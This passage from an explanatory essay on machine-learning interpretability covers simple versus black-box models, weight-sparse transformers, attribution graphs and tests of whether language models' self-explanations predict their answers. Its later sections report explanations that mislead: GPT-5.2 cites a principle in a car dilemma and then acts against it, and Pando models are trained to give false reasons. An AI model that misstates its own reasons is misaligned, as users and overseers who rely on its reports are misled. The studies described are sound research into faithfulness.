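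Her case rests partly on the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best. She argues that for many datasets, many different models predict about equally well, and that such a large and varied set probably includes a simple one.

In lending, a simpler model may make hardly any more mistakes than the best one. Even the best model makes many, because repayment depends partly on illness, job loss and luck, which no application form records. If a lender tests a model with a true error rate of 12 per cent on 1,000 loans, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about one percentage point. Developers may therefore be giving up simplicity for improvements that aren't real.

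But a large Rashomon set may not contain a simple model. Infinitely many neural networks compute the parity of twenty features, since doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the network's output. Yet if all inputs are equally common, a decision tree of depth 19 is right only half the time, because each leaf receives as many odd inputs as even ones. Few real datasets resemble parity, but only experiments can show how often a simple model is good enough.

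Wu and colleagues found that small trees did noticeably worse than networks on sepsis and HIV data, which is evidence against Rudin's view. It doesn't refute that view, because the trees came from an ordinary routine rather than an optimal search, and the data were series of measurements over time. However, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) say in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues gives strong evidence against the trade-off. That comparison concentrated on generalised additive models, which add up one curve per feature.

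Billa and colleagues ran a much broader comparison of interpretable methods, on 216 real tabular datasets. They limited ordinary decision trees to a depth of six, tuned every method separately for each dataset, and tested the resulting models on data they hadn't seen.

| | Predicting a number | Predicting yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 137 | 79 |
| Methods | 9 | 7 |
| Most accurate | Explainable boosting machines | Explainable boosting machines, by a little |
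| Next | Symbolic regression, additive neural networks, lasso with polynomial terms | No clear order |
| Least accurate | Trees, nearest neighbours, linear models | Naive Bayes |

An explainable boosting machine is a generalised additive model that learns its curves by boosting and can include interactions between features. Billa and colleagues class it as decomposable and trees as simulatable. A person can read each curve, but has to use all of them to predict one case. When predicting numbers, the models that were easiest to simulate were often clearly less accurate than other models that people also call interpretable. So evidence that additive models can match black boxes, like that of Kruschel and colleagues, doesn't show that a depth-four tree can match them.

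The exception was symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. It ranked below the boosting machines, but their scores did not differ significantly in a direct comparison. A person can work through a short formula with a calculator, so in this case a model that people can simulate came close to the best.

For yes-or-no predictions, trees and logistic regression did about as well as most of the other methods. GOSDT's trees were much smaller than ordinary ones and only slightly less accurate, but took about a hundred times as long to train. The extra training time seems reasonable for a lender, which trains the model once and then uses it on thousands of applicants. The lasso also had fewer non-zero weights than plain linear regression, without a significant loss of accuracy.

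The benchmark shows how much accuracy developers lose by choosing one interpretable method over another. It included no black-box models, so it can't show how much they lose by avoiding black boxes altogether or settle the dispute with Rudin's critics.

Tabular data also suits simple models best, because each column usually means something to the reader. The clinician who read a decision tree about whether sepsis patients needed a ventilator recognised breathing rate and blood oxygen as sensible tests. For speech, the same method used 26 acoustic measurements that few people could interpret, and its advantage appeared only when the average path through the tree had 20 to 30 tests.

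Images are harder still, because a single pixel means almost nothing, and a tree that tests twenty of them could change its answer if the object moved slightly to the left. Wu and colleagues leave such inputs to future work. A person can simulate a linear model that counts words, as in the spam filter, but the model gives the same score to "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The systems that handle word order well are large neural networks, and even the sparse transformers that researchers have trained to be easier to read are far too big to run by hand.

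## Neural networks broken into readable parts

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, have far too many weights for anyone to calculate their output by hand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hope that people can understand these models by dividing them into parts with recognisable meanings. That would make a model decomposable, but a person might still be unable to work out what it will do.

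Single units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to something a person would recognise, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas. They call these patterns features, but "internal features" is clearer because "feature" can also mean an input variable, such as a debt ratio. A circuit is a group of units or internal features and the connections through which they produce a particular behaviour.

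### A language model with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network. They gradually reduced the number they kept, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each unit then had only a few connections, which made the network less likely to spread one concept over many units.

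The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to pick one of two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that kept the error below a set level. It removed nodes, such as single units, by fixing them at their average values. The size of a circuit is its number of edges, the non-zero weights between the remaining nodes.

One task involves quotation marks. A Python programmer can open a piece of text with a single or a double mark but has to close it with the same kind. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and nine edges, and it works as follows:

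1. In an early layer, one unit is active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single.
2. In a later layer, an attention head, which is a component that copies information from earlier positions in the text, uses the first unit to locate the mark and copies the value of the second.
3. A positive value leads the model to predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

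Anyone can simulate this circuit by finding the opening mark and repeating it. But the circuit only chooses between two marks. It doesn't predict the text after the opening mark or when that text will end.

A second circuit determines whether to close a Python list with one square bracket or, if the list is inside another list, with two. It detects each opening bracket, averages these detections over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Unlike a count of brackets, this average depends on the length of the text. Two opening brackets among ten symbols give an average of 0.2, but two among forty give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 given by one bracket among ten.

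Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and that stray opening brackets in a comment would make it close a simple list twice. Both predictions were correct. The long lists also caused errors in "dense" models of similar ability, in which nearly all weights are non-zero. The clerk who calculated a network's outputs without knowing what they meant could not have foreseen the model's two failures, but the researchers could because they understood what the circuit was doing.

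At the same level of general ability, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense ones, but the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. Making a model sparser shrank its circuits but made it worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights had smaller circuits and predicted code better, but the researchers have had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones. They interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

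*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This is good evidence of decomposability, but explaining the weights doesn't reduce their number. Reading explanations of ten million weights, at five seconds each, would take 1,736 eight-hour days.

Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviours to have extremely large circuits, and they accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description. This is plausible, since most large decision trees have no short description either.

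### A graph for a single prompt

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic started from finished models instead of training sparse ones. They replaced the layers that process each position in the text with millions of internal features, of which only about a hundred are active at any position. The resulting surrogate is not very accurate. For a small research model, the best version predicted the same next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones.

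To explain what the model does with one prompt, the researchers copy the original's attention patterns into the surrogate and add a correction wherever the two still differ. The surrogate's output then matches the original's exactly, but only for that prompt. The result is drawn as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, the active internal features, the corrections and the possible outputs, and whose edges show how much each node adds to another. The graph is a local explanation, like the linear formula that matched the mortgage network at one input, and it may reach the right output by different steps from the original model's.

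*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In a simplified graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. The graph also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the original model uses the Texas step too.

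The simplified graph has only a few boxes, but the full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues use a program to remove the less influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. The remaining graph explains a single token and often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. At five seconds per edge, a person would need almost 28 hours to read 20,000 of them.

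The program can remove more, but the graph then explains less. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the researchers give these figures:

| Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score is roughly the share of the input to influential nodes that comes from parts the graph still shows, rather than from corrections or removed nodes. The researchers then group related nodes by hand to reduce the graph to a few boxes, which loses more detail. A decision tree avoids this compromise because a path through it always guarantees the prediction.

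Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they think they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. One reason the graphs fail is that they don't explain the model's attention patterns. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to features that mark B as the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

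Ameisen and colleagues want a description of the whole model, with parts and connections that hold for every input, and they say their work falls short of this. The surrogate has fixed weights between its features, but many of the largest weights have no effect because they connect features that are never active together. After the researchers filtered these out, more of the connections made sense, but most of the overall structure remained hard to understand.

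The researchers had more success with the addition of numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, some features determine that the sum ends in 5 and others that it is around 92, which together give 95. The same kinds of connections handle other sums. They could check each feature on all 10,000 possible problems, which nobody can do for ordinary language. The check revealed mistakes in their labels. From examples of text, they had taken one feature to represent any sum ending in 5, but it responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.

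Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced that anyone could generate these graphs for some popular open models and explore them online. This makes the models more transparent, but Lindsey and colleagues warn that their viewer takes time to learn, and even an expert has to interpret the graph.

### Asking the model to explain itself

A language model can also explain its own answer in a few plain sentences. These explanations are easy to read but may be untrue. Researchers have tested whether they help someone predict the model's answer to a related question. This is called counterfactual simulatability.

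A model might say that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals do. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that a reader would then expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the answer about dolphins was correct. Testing explanations this way is harder with longer outputs. A reader might predict that a news summary will mention the key event, but can't predict the summary's exact wording.

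Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 language models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each related question described another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the answers, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

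(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, the score is 30 per cent, because the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about itself that other models don't have.

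But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The men died in both cases, although anyone relying on the stated principle would have expected the model to go straight again.

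*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit on a different set of tasks. Explanations given by two Qwen models didn't help other language models predict what the Qwen models would do. After training meant to improve them, the explanations helped weak predictors. But they made strong predictors worse, because many of their confident claims about what would change the answer were wrong.

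*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether such explanations come from real introspection and whether existing tests can show that they do. One difficulty is that a language model may answer differently when asked the same question again. Mayne and colleagues recorded only one answer per question, so some of the wrong predictions may be due to chance rather than a bad explanation.

All these predictors were AI systems. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, an older model, would answer yes-or-no questions of general knowledge. With explanations, people's accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy amounts to about 14 more correct answers in 700, which could easily be chance, though Hong and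 Roth count it as an improvement. The increase in confidence is much larger, and the accuracy figures don't justify it.

The AI predictors in the same study appeared to gain far more than people did, about 15 percentage points for the stronger and 30 for the weaker, but the gains are hard to compare. On one type of question, the weaker predictor was right only 40.5 per cent of the time without an explanation, which is worse than tossing a coin. If it could decline to guess, as seems likely, some of its gain came from answering more often.

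### Decision trees hidden in language models

Nobody knows the true rule behind an ordinary language model's answers, so it is hard to tell how close an explanation comes to it. To avoid this problem, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 versions of a model with about two billion weights, teaching each version to give the same yes-or-no answers as a random decision tree. The trees were one to four levels deep, and the inputs had ten named features, such as the colour of a car.

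A third of the models learned to state the true reasons for their answers, a third learned to give false reasons that mentioned only irrelevant features, and a third were not trained to explain their answers. An AI system then received ten inputs with a model's answers, plus the output of at most one interpretability method, and wrote down its guess at the rule. A second AI system applied that rule to 90 new inputs.

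| Information added to the ten examples | No explanation training | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the models for their reasons worked best when those reasons were true. Otherwise, relevance patching worked best. It estimates how much each input feature contributes to the output by working backwards through the network. Circuit tracing, which produces attribution graphs, gave no reliable benefit. According to Zhong and colleagues, most methods that look inside the model mainly detect which features the input mentions, rather than which affect the decision.

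Accuracy fell quickly as the trees got deeper. In models without explanation training, predictions based on relevance patching were 97 per cent correct at depth one but only 61 per cent correct at depth four, where guessing would give about 50 per cent. Ten examples can reach at most ten of the 16 leaves in a full tree of depth four, which partly explains the drop, and more examples helped every method.

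Anyone could follow one of these trees on paper in four tests or fewer. Once the same rule was spread over the weights of a language model, current methods often couldn't recover it, even though the researchers had made the problem easier than a real one by using short rules and clearly labelled features. The experiment is a limited test of circuit tracing because it used one small model, gave the graphs to an AI system instead of a trained researcher, and didn't ask people to predict the model's outputs.

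### Explanations that only an AI system can use

AI systems make the predictions in most of these experiments because they are cheap and fast. They may also become the main readers of explanations. Gao and colleagues think that understanding large circuits may require automation, and Ameisen and colleagues remark in passing that it may one day be enough for an AI to be able to interpret internal features. It is debatable whether people could understand such an explanation.

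An explanation that a person can use only with the help of an AI system could reasonably count as accessible, because accessibility depends on the tools a person has, and an AI system is a tool. Ana can already use a program to find the shortest reason for her approval in a tree too large for her to search. If an AI system can predict from an explanation what the lender's model will do, the explanation must contain useful information, and she can check a sample of the predictions by running the model. If every explanation had to be short enough for an unaided person, it might also have to leave out most of what a large model does.

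The main objection to using an AI system as the reader is that Ana could get the same predictions, without any errors, by running the lender's own model, but running a model doesn't count as simulating it. She would also have to trust a second model that she can't follow. Researchers also can't assume that an explanation that helps an AI system will help her. In Hong and Roth's study, the AI predictor and the human participants gave the same yes-or-no prediction only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for coin tosses.

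A list of predictions from an AI system answers Ana's what-if questions but doesn't let her judge whether the lender's reasons are fair. A short written rule does, because she can apply it herself and object to it. The first AI system in *Pando* wrote such rules, and a person could have applied them in place of the second system. The rule may be wrong, as many were for the deeper trees, so Ana would still have to compare it with the model's real decisions before relying on it.
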